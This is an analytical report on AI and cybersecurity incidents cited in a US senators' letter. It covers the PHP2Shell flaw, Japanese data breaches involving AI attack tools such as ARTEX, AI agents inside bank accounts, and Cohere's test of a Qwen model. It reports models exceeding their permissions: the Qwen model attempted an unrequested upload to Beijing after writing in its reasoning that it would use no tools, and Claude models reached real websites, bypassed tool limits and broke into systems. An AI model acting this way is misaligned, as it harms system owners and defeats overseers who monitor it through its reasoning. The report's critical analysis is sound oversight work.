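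These figures count systems that were connected to the internet, not systems an attacker could have broken into, but they suggest that the senators are right to ask for protection as well as patches. Using AI to write this patch in half the time would not have helped anyone on PHP 7.

### The shutdowns and the 70% figure

Hundreds of company and government websites went offline on 21 October, according to Greig. Sabin's examples include certain Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan. The owners took their sites down as a precaution. Sabin reports that officials "from the U.S. to Japan" were telling companies to install the patch or consider taking their sites down to avoid an attack, and that the owners in these examples brought their sites back once they had patched them. The downtime reflected operators' caution and did not establish that anyone had hacked the sites, a distinction Popular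 AI (2026) also makes in *PHP2Shell*, a newsletter.

Attempted attacks were certainly under way. Cloudflare reported some, and such reports were one reason for the official warnings. But on the afternoon of the release, Sabin still described a wave of break-ins as something defenders feared for the coming weeks. The senators correctly write that governments and companies shut down websites to patch them. Operators, not attackers, took part of the web offline in response to the AI-discovered flaws. This disruption supports the senators' premise that patching can interrupt essential services.

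Sabin links the 70% figure to W3Techs, a company that surveys which technologies websites use. It is the share of websites that run PHP, among those whose programming language W3Techs can identify, so it is an upper limit on how many sites might have been exposed. How many an attacker could have taken over also depended on the version of PHP, the type of server, the site's own software and any temporary block. CBS News nevertheless described the bug as "affecting 70% of the world's websites" in the full title of *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026), and the Wiz researchers wrote in their title that it affected 70% of the internet. The senators, following CNN, wrote more carefully that the problem could affect up to 70%.

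### After the emergency

Tzadik and colleagues had written that the October patch fixed the problem at its core and removed all its variants. Two days later, on 23 October, PHP's developers warned that another update was coming to fix at least one critical flaw. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) identifies one of the flaws as CVE-2026-115560, which could also lead to remote code execution. It could be exploited only on sites that combined particular settings with particular code, and the developers said that all the critical issues in the update required unusual setups.

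They gave few details. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 26 October that there would be no emergency patch this time. The article counts the new bug as part of PHP2Shell. If that is correct, the Wiz researchers were too confident about the first fix.

The next security releases listed in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) came on 19 November, two days after the senators' letter. Their version numbers directly follow those of the emergency patches, so operators presumably waited 27 days from the warning to the update. The delay was probably reasonable for a flaw that few sites were exposed to. It gave the developers time to test and spared thousands of operators a second emergency in the same week. But everyone who had hurried to patch in October had to patch again within a month. If AI keeps finding serious flaws in the same software, the number of updates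 could become as much of a burden as the urgency of any one of them.

### The load on the maintainers

A week before the release, while the security team was secretly finishing the patches, one of its members published an account of its workload, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Between 1 July and 14 October, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that did not describe a vulnerability, duplicated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. The team closed about one such report a day, or seven for every CVE, and still had a backlog.

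AI is a large part of the reason. Daubois writes that AI tools have made security reports much easier to write, so PHP gets far more of them than it used to. But ruling out unedited model output about a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. Somebody had to read every one of the closed reports, though some were useful because they described ordinary bugs or places where the team could make PHP more robust.

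The team also uses AI in its own work. OpenAI gave it access to Daybreak Red, a tool restricted to approved defenders, which helps check whether a reported attack works and group reports with the same cause. People still decide on every report and write or review every patch. That limits how fast the team can work, but it is hard to see a safe alternative when a wrong change to PHP's memory handling could break a large part of the web.

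Daubois also advises people who report flaws to explain the impact, meaning what an attacker controls and what the attacker gains. Reports most often neglect this part, though the team uses it to judge how severe a flaw is. Judging flaws this way is sensible for an overloaded team, but it helps explain what went wrong in 2024. The out-of-memory problem had no proven impact then, so the team put it off. The AI-assisted researchers supplied the missing proof, and one of their reports, which included a working attack, did more for PHP's security than many reports of possible crashes.

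More money had also arrived by then. The foundation set up a team for security across the PHP ecosystem in May 2026, took on Daubois in July to help with reports, and added another developer in September. It says several people could not have worked on the repair full time without its funding. If Calif's report had arrived a year earlier, it would have gone to a smaller team that still decided by consensus, and the response might well have taken longer than 71 days.

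The senators' plan fits the PHP case least well when it comes to repairs. They want AI to search widely used software continuously, and PHP is the kind of software they have in mind. But the search took days, while choosing, writing and coordinating the repair took months, even after everyone agreed that it was urgent. A grand challenge that paid for more searching, but not for more people like Daubois, would lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be repaired.

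## Cyberattacks in Japan and other intrusions that used AI

The third of the four developments the senators cite is a series of cyberattacks in Japan in autumn 2026. Unlike the researchers who attacked PHP with AI to help protect it, these hackers stole personal data from dozens of companies and public bodies. Investigators have good evidence that some of the attackers used AI, but they lack such evidence for the attacks on most of the individual victims, including the two that journalists have connected most directly with the letter.

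### The leaks of autumn 2026

The figures below come from four news articles: *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (Xinhua, 2026), *Japan Airlines warns of data breach* (Greig, The Record, 2026), *City of Osaka warns of data breach impacting 1 million* (Greig, The Record, 2026) and *日本資安風暴擴大！逾5162萬個資外洩 日航、萬代南夢宮也傳災情* (徐, 2026). Several are the breached organization's first estimate of how many people the leak could affect.

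| Organization | Data affected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka Metropolitan University | At least 130,000 students and teachers | Xinhua |
| Mr. Max, a discount retailer | Up to 1.7 million customers | Xinhua |
| GMO Research & AI, an internet company | Up to 948,500 member records | Xinhua |
| Monogatari, a restaurant operator | More than 10 million pieces of customer information | Xinhua |
| Daiwa Securities, a brokerage | About 110,000 customers | Xinhua |
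| Capcom, a games company | 11.7 million people | Greig |
| Burger King Japan | 11 million people | Greig |
| Japan Airlines | 92,000 customers | Greig |
| Ymirlink, an email delivery service | More than 51.62 million records | 徐 |
| Arara, an email delivery service | 77 million email addresses, over 1 million of them from the City of Osaka's system | Greig |

Most of this data consists of contact details. Some leaks were more serious. Hackers took the passport numbers, frequent flyer numbers, email addresses and phone numbers of about 2,000 Japan Airlines customers. At GMO Research & AI, hackers exchanged members' reward points, worth about $18,000, for gift card codes. A suspected ransomware attack (in which criminals lock up a victim's computers and demand payment) stopped about 500 servers at the university, which cancelled lectures.

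Hackers often reached an organization's data through a supplier. Because one supplier can serve many organizations, a count of victims can greatly overstate the number of attacks. The hackers got the Japan Airlines data from Amadeus, which runs the airline's reservation system. A contractor that maintained the City of Osaka's online services sent its emails through Arara. One attack on Arara on 2 November exposed addresses belonging to nearly 400 of its customers, including the games company Sega. The hackers also used Arara to send millions of emails made to look as if they came from card companies and financial institutions. Later in the month, *A Wave of Data Leaks in Japan* (Allen, 2026) traced leaks at hundreds of companies, including the bank SMBC and the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, to one marketing tool.

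*Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) reports a breach of an official website for electricity and gas trading. Days earlier, hackers claimed to have published customer data from a currency trading platform. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Muji, Matsuya, ANA and Foreign Ministry* also lists the retailer Muji, a second airline and people connected to the Foreign Ministry as victims.

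National totals are hard to interpret. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) counts 260 million individuals in leaks over about half a year, more than twice Japan's population, so many people must appear in several leaks. Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecoms company NTT, told Greig that hackers had stolen about 380 million pieces of personal data since the start of the year. She said October accounted for 58% of the year's reported incidents, and that criminals had already used some of the data for fraudulent securities transactions.

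### The Japanese government's response

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* that Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" by 12 October. Later that month, the party called for an emergency task force to strengthen AI defences, according to *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026).

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced emergency measures in early November. The government would use more AI for cyber defence, gather more information about threats, conduct offensive cyber operations and give victims more support. The government set aside about $62 million and urged companies to report attacks faster. Like the senators' letter, Takaichi's plan emphasizes defensive AI, but it also includes funding, which the senators do not propose, and offensive operations, which they do not mention.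 Matsubara welcomed the support for individual organizations, but told Greig that the funding had to be the start of a longer effort.

### How to tell whether an attack used AI

Calling an attack AI-enabled should mean that AI did a material part of the work and that somebody has evidence for it. That evidence may be any of the following, from strongest to weakest:

1. The AI provider's logs: the company that runs the model has a record of what the attacker asked for and what the model did.
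2. A recovered tool: investigators find an AI attack system on a server that the attackers used, ideally with a list of targets.
3. Investigators' inference: specialists see behaviour in the victim's records that looks more like an AI agent than a person or a simple program.
4. Assumption: somebody calls an attack AI-powered because other attacks at the time were.

Provider logs exist only when the attacker uses a company-hosted model. An attacker who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves none, so missing logs are weak evidence that AI was not used. The scale measures confidence that AI was involved, not how much of the work it did.

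### What investigators found in Japan

The first claims about AI were inferences. On 8 October, 井上 (2026) reported in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* the joint view of experts from three security companies that it had become harder to deny the misuse of AI than to affirm it. The next day サイバーセキュリティクラウド (2026), a company that protects websites, published *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*, an analysis of traffic from suspicious internet addresses. What looked like one attacker had used 326 addresses to make more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes, apparently judging each response before choosing the next step. The step-by-step judgement is stronger evidence of AI than the rapid switching of addresses, which an ordinary program can do, but traffic records cannot show whether a model or a person made the decisions.

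On 15 October, JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer emergency response team, published the first results from an examination of the attackers' own servers, in *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026). It confirmed that attackers had used AI to search for known vulnerabilities and to carry out attacks. This finding is valuable because the team has no product to sell. But outsiders cannot check it, because the team named no victims and the files it described are mostly ordinary tools for taking apart smartphone apps. The team also found attacks on services in other countries, and one of the servers it described had no direct connection with the Japanese leaks. According to 春夏冬's *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* (2026), on 23 October JPCERT/CC added attempted attacks with AI tools to its public warning about the leaks.

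The closest link between AI and actual leaks comes from GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, a security company in the same GMO group as GMO Research & AI. Its researchers had suspected AI from a victim's records, and in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), published on 19 October, they report finding ARTEX on a server behind the attacks. ARTEX is an AI system for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points. Whoever ran the server aimed it almost entirely at Japan, targeting about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry.

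The researchers then found six more servers that used AI, again mostly against Japanese companies, in industries such as retail, insurance and digital gifts. Eight of the companies they identified as targets had already announced leaks in September or October. Another attacker could have caused any one of these leaks, but it would be surprising if others had caused all eight. The researchers concluded that one group had caused several of the leaks, and they gave their information to the police.

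AI's share of the work varied widely. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), whose title means "Not only ARTEX", compares three servers that attackers used against Japan. On the first, AI agents handled the whole process. On the second, people planned the attacks and built the tools with AI's help. On the third, the only signs of AI were in how the tools were written, which is too little evidence to call the attacks AI-enabled. The researchers add that the attackers still got in the usual ways, through old systems exposed to the internet and faulty settings.

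In one of the company's cases, 44 AI agents worked together, from the first survey of a target to the theft of data. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that the attackers tested at least 19 organizations for vulnerabilities, at least 16 of them in Japan. The attackers may have broken into far fewer.

By mid-November JPCERT/CC and foreign security companies had found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks around the world since October. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), most hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX, and one held traces of a programming tool connected with Anthropic. Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, said the use of AI in cyberattacks was still at an early stage. The number suggests that these tools are common, but security teams also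 use them legitimately, so a server that hosts one was not necessarily used in an attack.

None of this shows that AI caused the surge. Matsubara dates its start to July, while the FBI dates the malicious use of ARTEX to August, so ARTEX probably did not start it. There are also other explanations. An executive at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security unit, told Anderson and colleagues that Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin, which were stealing data long before AI agents existed, carried out many of the attacks. Matsubara noted that the surge followed a new law that lets the government respond more forcefully to serious attacks, and that other countries would like to see how Japan responds. AI may still have made Japan an easier target. Experts told Anderson and colleagues that it helps criminals get past the language barrier, which used to give Japanese companies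 some protection.

### ARTEX and the FBI alert

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, four days before the senators' letter. ARTEX is the "Chinese tool" that Greig and Smalley mention in their article on the letter. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer published it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in July or August (accounts differ). The user states a goal in words, and the tool's AI agents plan the steps and carry them out with little further help.

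In the alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI describes attackers using ARTEX to automate intrusions "at machine speed", from first surveying a target to stealing its data. Some attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI also warns that people with little technical skill can now attack many organizations at once.

It gives two main examples:

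- In South Korea, criminals in search of money attacked financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people.
- In the United States, attackers compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. They then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organizations that depended on it.

The second figure counts organizations whose systems the attackers tried to enter. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state. Greig also cites attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and Greig and Smalley count dozens of attacks with the tool across Japan, South Korea and the United States.

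ARTEX works with almost any language model, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones. They favoured DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and fairly cheap, and did not appear to refuse requests presented as penetration testing. The senators are also concerned about Chinese models, but in the test they cite, a model did something its users had not asked for, whereas the danger here is that a model carries out an attacker's requests. Stricter safeguards at American companies would do little to stop attackers who already use Chinese models.

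The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and took it down in October. By then other people had copied it, and a commercial version was on sale. The FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427 panels seen between June and 24 November, about 90% of them first seen after the takedown. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the takedown did not stop ARTEX from spreading.

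Amazon's investigators, writing on the same day as the FBI, described separate Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then used those keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. The investigators wrote that such operations now run "with minimal human intervention". The FBI clarified in a second notice on 5 December that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It named no victims and gave no number of incidents. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had emerged linking the tool to the mid-November outages.

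### The Claude campaign of 2025

Anthropic had better evidence a year earlier. In November 2025 it disclosed that hackers, whom it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring, had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Anthropic's description of the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". (The news site MeriTalk dates the report to September, which is when Anthropic detected the activity.)

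The company put Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90%, a figure that Senators Hassan and Ernst repeated in their letter that December. In one case Claude mapped a victim's network by itself and picked out the most valuable databases. But the figure doesn't measure how much control Claude had. If an attack takes 50 steps and a person performs five of them, including choosing the target and approving the break-in and the theft, AI has done 90% of the work but the person has made the most important decisions.

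Some security specialists doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had not published technical details that other companies could have used to check their own systems, such as the attackers' internet addresses. Anthropic had conceded in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work.

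Tentler's objection is weaker now that investigators have found many attackers getting useful work out of models. The complaint about missing details still holds. Anthropic could see what its own model had done, an advantage no investigator in Japan had, but everyone else has to take its word for the 80 to 90% figure. It also had some commercial interest in showing that its model was capable and that it could catch people misusing it.

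### Where the incidents stand

| Evidence of AI use | Attacks | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | The Claude campaign of 2025 | Only Anthropic can see the logs |
| Recovered tool | The ARTEX server aimed at about 20 Japanese companies, the six related servers and the first two that Trend Micro compared | The victims' names, and which leaks the tools caused |
| Recovered tool or inference | The South Korean financial institutions and ConnectWise | How investigators identified ARTEX |
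| Inference | The 1,200 requests from 326 addresses | Whether a model or a person made the decisions |
| Assumption | The City of Osaka, Japan Airlines and most other named Japanese victims | Almost everything about the attackers' tools |

Some of the named victims may be among the eight companies. GMO Research & AI, for example, lost reward points, and one of the six servers was used mainly to target companies that deal in points and marketing. But GMO's researchers have not named the eight companies, so nobody outside the investigation can match them to particular leaks.

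The City of Osaka and Japan Airlines cannot be among the eight, because both announced their leaks after the researchers had published. In The Record, Greig and Smalley still use them as examples, linking the senators' point about Japan to the Osaka leak and their own remark about ARTEX attacks in Japan to the article on Japan Airlines. The Osaka article gives evidence of AI use only for the wave of attacks in general. In it, Matsubara said that recent breaches appeared to involve tools such as Claude and ARTEX, but that not every breach in the wave could be attributed to AI.

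The senators wrote that events in Japan illustrate exposure to "sophisticated cybersecurity threats bolstered by the power of AI". They name no victims, which makes their claim easier to defend. The evidence for the wave as a whole supports "bolstered", because JPCERT/CC and two security companies independently found AI on attackers' servers, and several targets of those servers lost data. It does not show that AI was behind most of the leaks, or that they would not have happened without it. "Sophisticated" is harder to justify, since Trend Micro's researchers found that the attackers got in through old systems and faulty settings.

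The Japanese cases therefore support some parts of the senators' plan more than others. Defensive AI that found and closed neglected systems could have stopped some of these attackers, whether or not they used AI. But patching the City of Osaka's own computers would not have protected the addresses, because they were on Arara's servers. The senators give priority to the suppliers of defence contractors and other organizations that matter to national security, and a company that sends emails for a city government might not qualify.

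## AI agents in bank accounts and a test of a Chinese model

The senators' other two examples concern AI that acts without permission. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI agents were appearing in customers' accounts at large US banks. The same month, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Nobody has shown that either caused harm. They matter to the senators' case because software increasingly acts by itself, and the people responsible for a computer system can't always tell what that software is doing or for whom.

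### What the banks noticed

Mills reported on 22 October that major US banks were detecting unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts. Mills names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. But only some banks knew of unauthorized access, and Mills does not say which.

The "unauthorized" access usually came from customers who had given an AI assistant their username and password and asked it to do something for them. Most banks require people to log in to their own accounts, so the access was unauthorized even though the customer had agreed to it. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that many cases were "just going to be customers giving their username or password" to an agent the bank had not yet vetted.

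Some banks noticed odder behaviour, with agents contacting call centres or appearing to do things the customer had not asked for. Mills does not describe these actions further, and they could be anything from opening an old statement to moving money. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes them as attempted transactions, which goes beyond the original report. Mills reports no theft or other loss. The executives who called the situation "horrifying" were worried about what an agent might do, especially one a customer had allowed to buy things or transfer funds.

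Nearly all of this comes from sources Mills does not name. Two banks commented on the record, but neither confirmed the story. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, said customers should not give their login details to anyone. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although unnamed sources told Mills that the bank had begun blocking third-party agents. Both accounts could be true, since a bank may block ordinary assistants as a precaution without having seen one misbehave, and "rogue" would not normally describe an assistant doing what its user asked.

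It is unsurprising that the sources are anonymous, because no bank wants to advertise a weakness. But banks also have something to gain from the story. An assistant that compares savings accounts may well recommend a competitor, and security is a more respectable reason for blocking it than fear of losing customers.

### Whose agent is it?

A report of an AI agent in a bank account could mean three quite different things. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to list the subscriptions she pays for but no longer uses.

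| Kind of agent | What happens | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-sent | The agent logs in with her password and makes the list | Her instructions match what the agent did |
| Overreaching | The agent makes the list, then cancels two subscriptions and moves $300 between her accounts | Her instructions do not cover the cancellations or the transfer |
| Criminal | Somebody who has stolen her password sends an agent to copy her account history | She never gave any agent her password |

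The bank can't see any of the evidence in the last column. A correct password shows only that the visitor knows it. Many banks also send a one-time code to the customer's phone, but a customer who wants the agent to get in will share the code, and criminals often trick people into sharing it too.

Banks have other clues, such as the device, the internet address and the rhythm of typing and clicking. An agent that works inside the customer's browser has the customer's device and address. One that runs on a technology company's servers connects from a data centre, which looks suspicious even when the agent is legitimate. Inhuman speed may show that a program is at work, but not who controls it. A criminal could also use the same commercial assistant as the customer.

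Overreach is even harder to recognize. The $300 transfer looks the same in the bank's records whether or not the customer asked for it, because she gave the assistant its instructions on another company's computers. One executive told Mills that banks struggle both to tell agents apart and to know whether the user authorized them. The categories can also overlap. A criminal might take control of a customer's agent after she has given it access to her account, by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads.

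The distinction affects who pays if money goes missing. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a bank bears most of the loss when a thief uses stolen login details and the customer reports it promptly. But a customer who gives the login to someone else is generally liable for whatever that person transfers, even beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop the transfers. Regulators wrote this provision with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is far from clear how it applies to software. If it covers AI assistants, a customer whose assistant transferred more than she allowed could bear more of the loss than one whose password was stolen.

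### Blocking agents, and the customer's side

According to Mills's sources, Morgan Stanley has started blocking third-party agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Banks are also rewriting their terms of service and planning how to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after a serious incident.

Banks can easily block AI agents that identify themselves, but criminals will make their agents look as human as possible. If banks refuse every agent they recognize, developers of honest assistants will have a reason to disguise them too, which would make criminal agents harder to find.

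Read-only access is more promising, and most banks already allow it or are moving that way. The customer logs in on the bank's own site and approves a particular app, and the bank then gives the app a digital key that lets it read the account but not move money. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already have this kind of access. The app never needs the password, the bank knows which app is connecting, and either the bank or the customer can cancel the key. An overreaching agent with such a key could still misuse what it read, but it could not make the $300 transfer. Read-only access doesn't stop a criminal who has the password, but once honest agents use keys, any agent that logs in with a password deserves more suspicion.

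Customers have good reasons to want these tools. An agent can check every statement for duplicate charges and forgotten subscriptions, which few people do, and it may be the easiest way for people with poor sight to manage an account. Several executives admitted to Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground, but for now they consider being permissive too risky.

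Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give customers their account information in electronic form on request, and the act's definition of a consumer includes an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share this data free of charge with companies the customer had authorized. Banking groups sued immediately, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its powers and put customers' data at risk. In August 2025 the bureau reopened the rule, asking among other things who counts as a representative and whether banks may charge for the data.

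That dispute began with budgeting apps and payment companies, but AI agents make it more important. If a company that runs an agent counts as the customer's representative, a bank will find it hard to justify a complete ban on agents. The right mainly covers access to information, though, so it helps a customer who wants an agent to read her statements much more than one who wants it to pay her bills.

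### The test of Qwen

Cohere's evidence is far more detailed than the banks'. It concerns Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model. Alibaba publishes its parameters (the numbers that make up the model), so anyone can download and run it. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model has 125 billion parameters, of which only 6 billion are active at a time. Willison also ran compressed versions on a small desktop machine. Alibaba released the model on 24 August, and people had downloaded it more than three million times by late October, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

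Many companies choose open-weight models because they believe their data is safe if the model runs on their own servers. Cohere disputes this in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. A model by itself only produces text and cannot send anything anywhere. A company turns it into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out the commands it writes. If that software can reach the internet, so can the agent, even on the company's own servers.

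Cohere's researchers ran the model in a sandbox using CTI-REALM, Microsoft's set of test tasks for agents that do a security analyst's work. One task was to write a rule for detecting when someone downloads and runs a malicious file. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model instead inspected the machine's temporary files, available programs and network settings, then issued a command to upload a short piece of test text to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The text contained nothing the model had found on the machine. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

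Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. That mismatch may be the test's most useful result for anyone who supervises agents, because companies often monitor an agent by reading its reasoning. A supervisor doing so here would have expected the model to take no action.

#### How often it happened

Cohere puts the frequency at fewer than one in 100,000 calls (single requests to the model). When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

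A rate based on so few events is very imprecise. If researchers see one event in 100,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. Cohere warns of up to 100 attempts a week at a company whose agents take 10 million actions a week. This estimate applies the rate of one in 100,000 to those 10 million actions. It holds only if the agents' work resembles Cohere's tests, and few businesses regularly ask an agent to write rules about malicious downloads.

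*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers then looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and having it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials, though the sandbox held none. After the researchers changed the command slightly, the share of completions that contained an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. In a separate offline test, the model worked around a refusal when it lacked administrator rights.

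These percentages are much more alarming than one in 100,000, but Franzen points out that they measure how the model responds to deliberate cues, not how often it would try such connections on its own.

#### Innocent explanations

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. It could plausibly be a leftover, because developers train agents by having them practise on computers, and Alibaba's would naturally store files on Alibaba's own cloud. If the training data included such uploads, the model might occasionally repeat one in the wrong context. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, made a similar guess and called Cohere's announcement overblown. Other critics asked whether anyone would be suspicious if an American model tried to send a file to Amazon's storage service.

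Several people who work in security also suggested that the model was testing its rule. Someone who writes a rule to detect suspicious transfers may well make a harmless transfer first to see what it looks like in the records. One critic who writes such rules professionally called the result a "nothingburger". The testing explanation fits the facts less well, because the task concerned downloading and running a file, whereas the model tried to upload one to an outside address that nobody had mentioned.

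After Cohere's announcement, VentureBeat, for which Franzen writes, sent a harmless request to the address, and Alibaba Cloud replied that no such storage space existed. The storage space may have existed when Cohere ran the test, and Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it. But one would expect it to be missing if the model was repeating an old address from a training machine that Alibaba had since shut down.

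The most likely explanation is therefore a leftover from training. A spy who wanted to steal data would be unlikely to design a model that very rarely sends a fixed test text to a place that might not exist. Cohere's tests cannot rule out a hidden function triggered by a rare signal, because such a function would also show no sign of itself most of the time. Only Alibaba could settle the matter by examining its training data. Cornelißen writes that the company had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, but a day's silence is not evidence for either explanation. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) says only that the company was not immediately available outside business hours.

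An accidental upload can still do damage, because the next one might contain a customer file instead of a test text. Cohere notes that on a developer's laptop, the request could have reached the server.

#### What the test leaves out

Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", so it competes with Qwen and profits if customers distrust Chinese models. After the first criticism, it published the record of the event and a script for reproducing it, which lets outsiders check what the model did without trusting Cohere.

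The greater weakness is that Cohere published no equivalent results for its own models, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's open-weight models or other Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Perhaps every model trained on its developer's cloud attempts such an upload once in a few hundred thousand calls. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst also generalized from one Qwen model to Qwen models as a group, which the senators did not do. He said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", but Cohere had reported the attempted upload for only one of them.

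The senators could have made more of the fact that the model in Cohere's test was doing defensive work when it tried to connect to an outside system without permission. They list such connections among their worries, but they also want hospitals, utilities and banks to use agents that do this kind of work, such as writing detection rules and patches.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

American models have done similar things, with more effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude did the following:

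- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- reached data that a site had reserved for people with an access token or those who paid a fee
- got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organizations, partly at their request. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic also withheld some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems.

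Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than several earlier ones. On 30 July it had disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public versions, which is normal in tests of hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently made a similar disclosure.

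Claude's incidents had worse outcomes than Qwen's, since Claude reached real websites and broke into real systems, while Qwen's upload failed. That doesn't mean Claude is the more dangerous model, because Anthropic searched its own records on an enormous scale and published what it found, while Alibaba has published nothing comparable about Qwen. If a government judged models by the number of disclosed incidents, it would punish the companies that look for them.

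The senators knew about the American cases, since their October letter opened with incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November they cited only the Chinese case, which could suggest to readers that unauthorized connections are a foreign problem. A hospital that banned Qwen but gave Claude unlimited internet access would still be at risk. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload because it had no outside connection, and it would have stopped any other model too. Most useful agents need some connection, but an owner can limit it to a list of approved addresses.

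### Estimating how common such behaviour is

Reported rates of unauthorized behaviour differ by a factor of millions. The events in this table also range in seriousness from a failed upload to a break-in.

| Source of evidence | Cases found | Amount examined | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
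| Cohere's test of Qwen | Not stated | Not stated | Less than 1 in 100,000 calls |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Banks' reports | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

The highest rate comes from the conditions most likely to cause misbehavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. A model working under these conditions can be expected to misbehave more often than one that answers customers' emails.

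In many of the 481 million transcripts, Claude had little chance to do anything wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this search found. The four cases are about 1 in 2.3 million of those transcripts, roughly fifty times the rate in the whole collection, because the same number of cases is divided by fewer transcripts.

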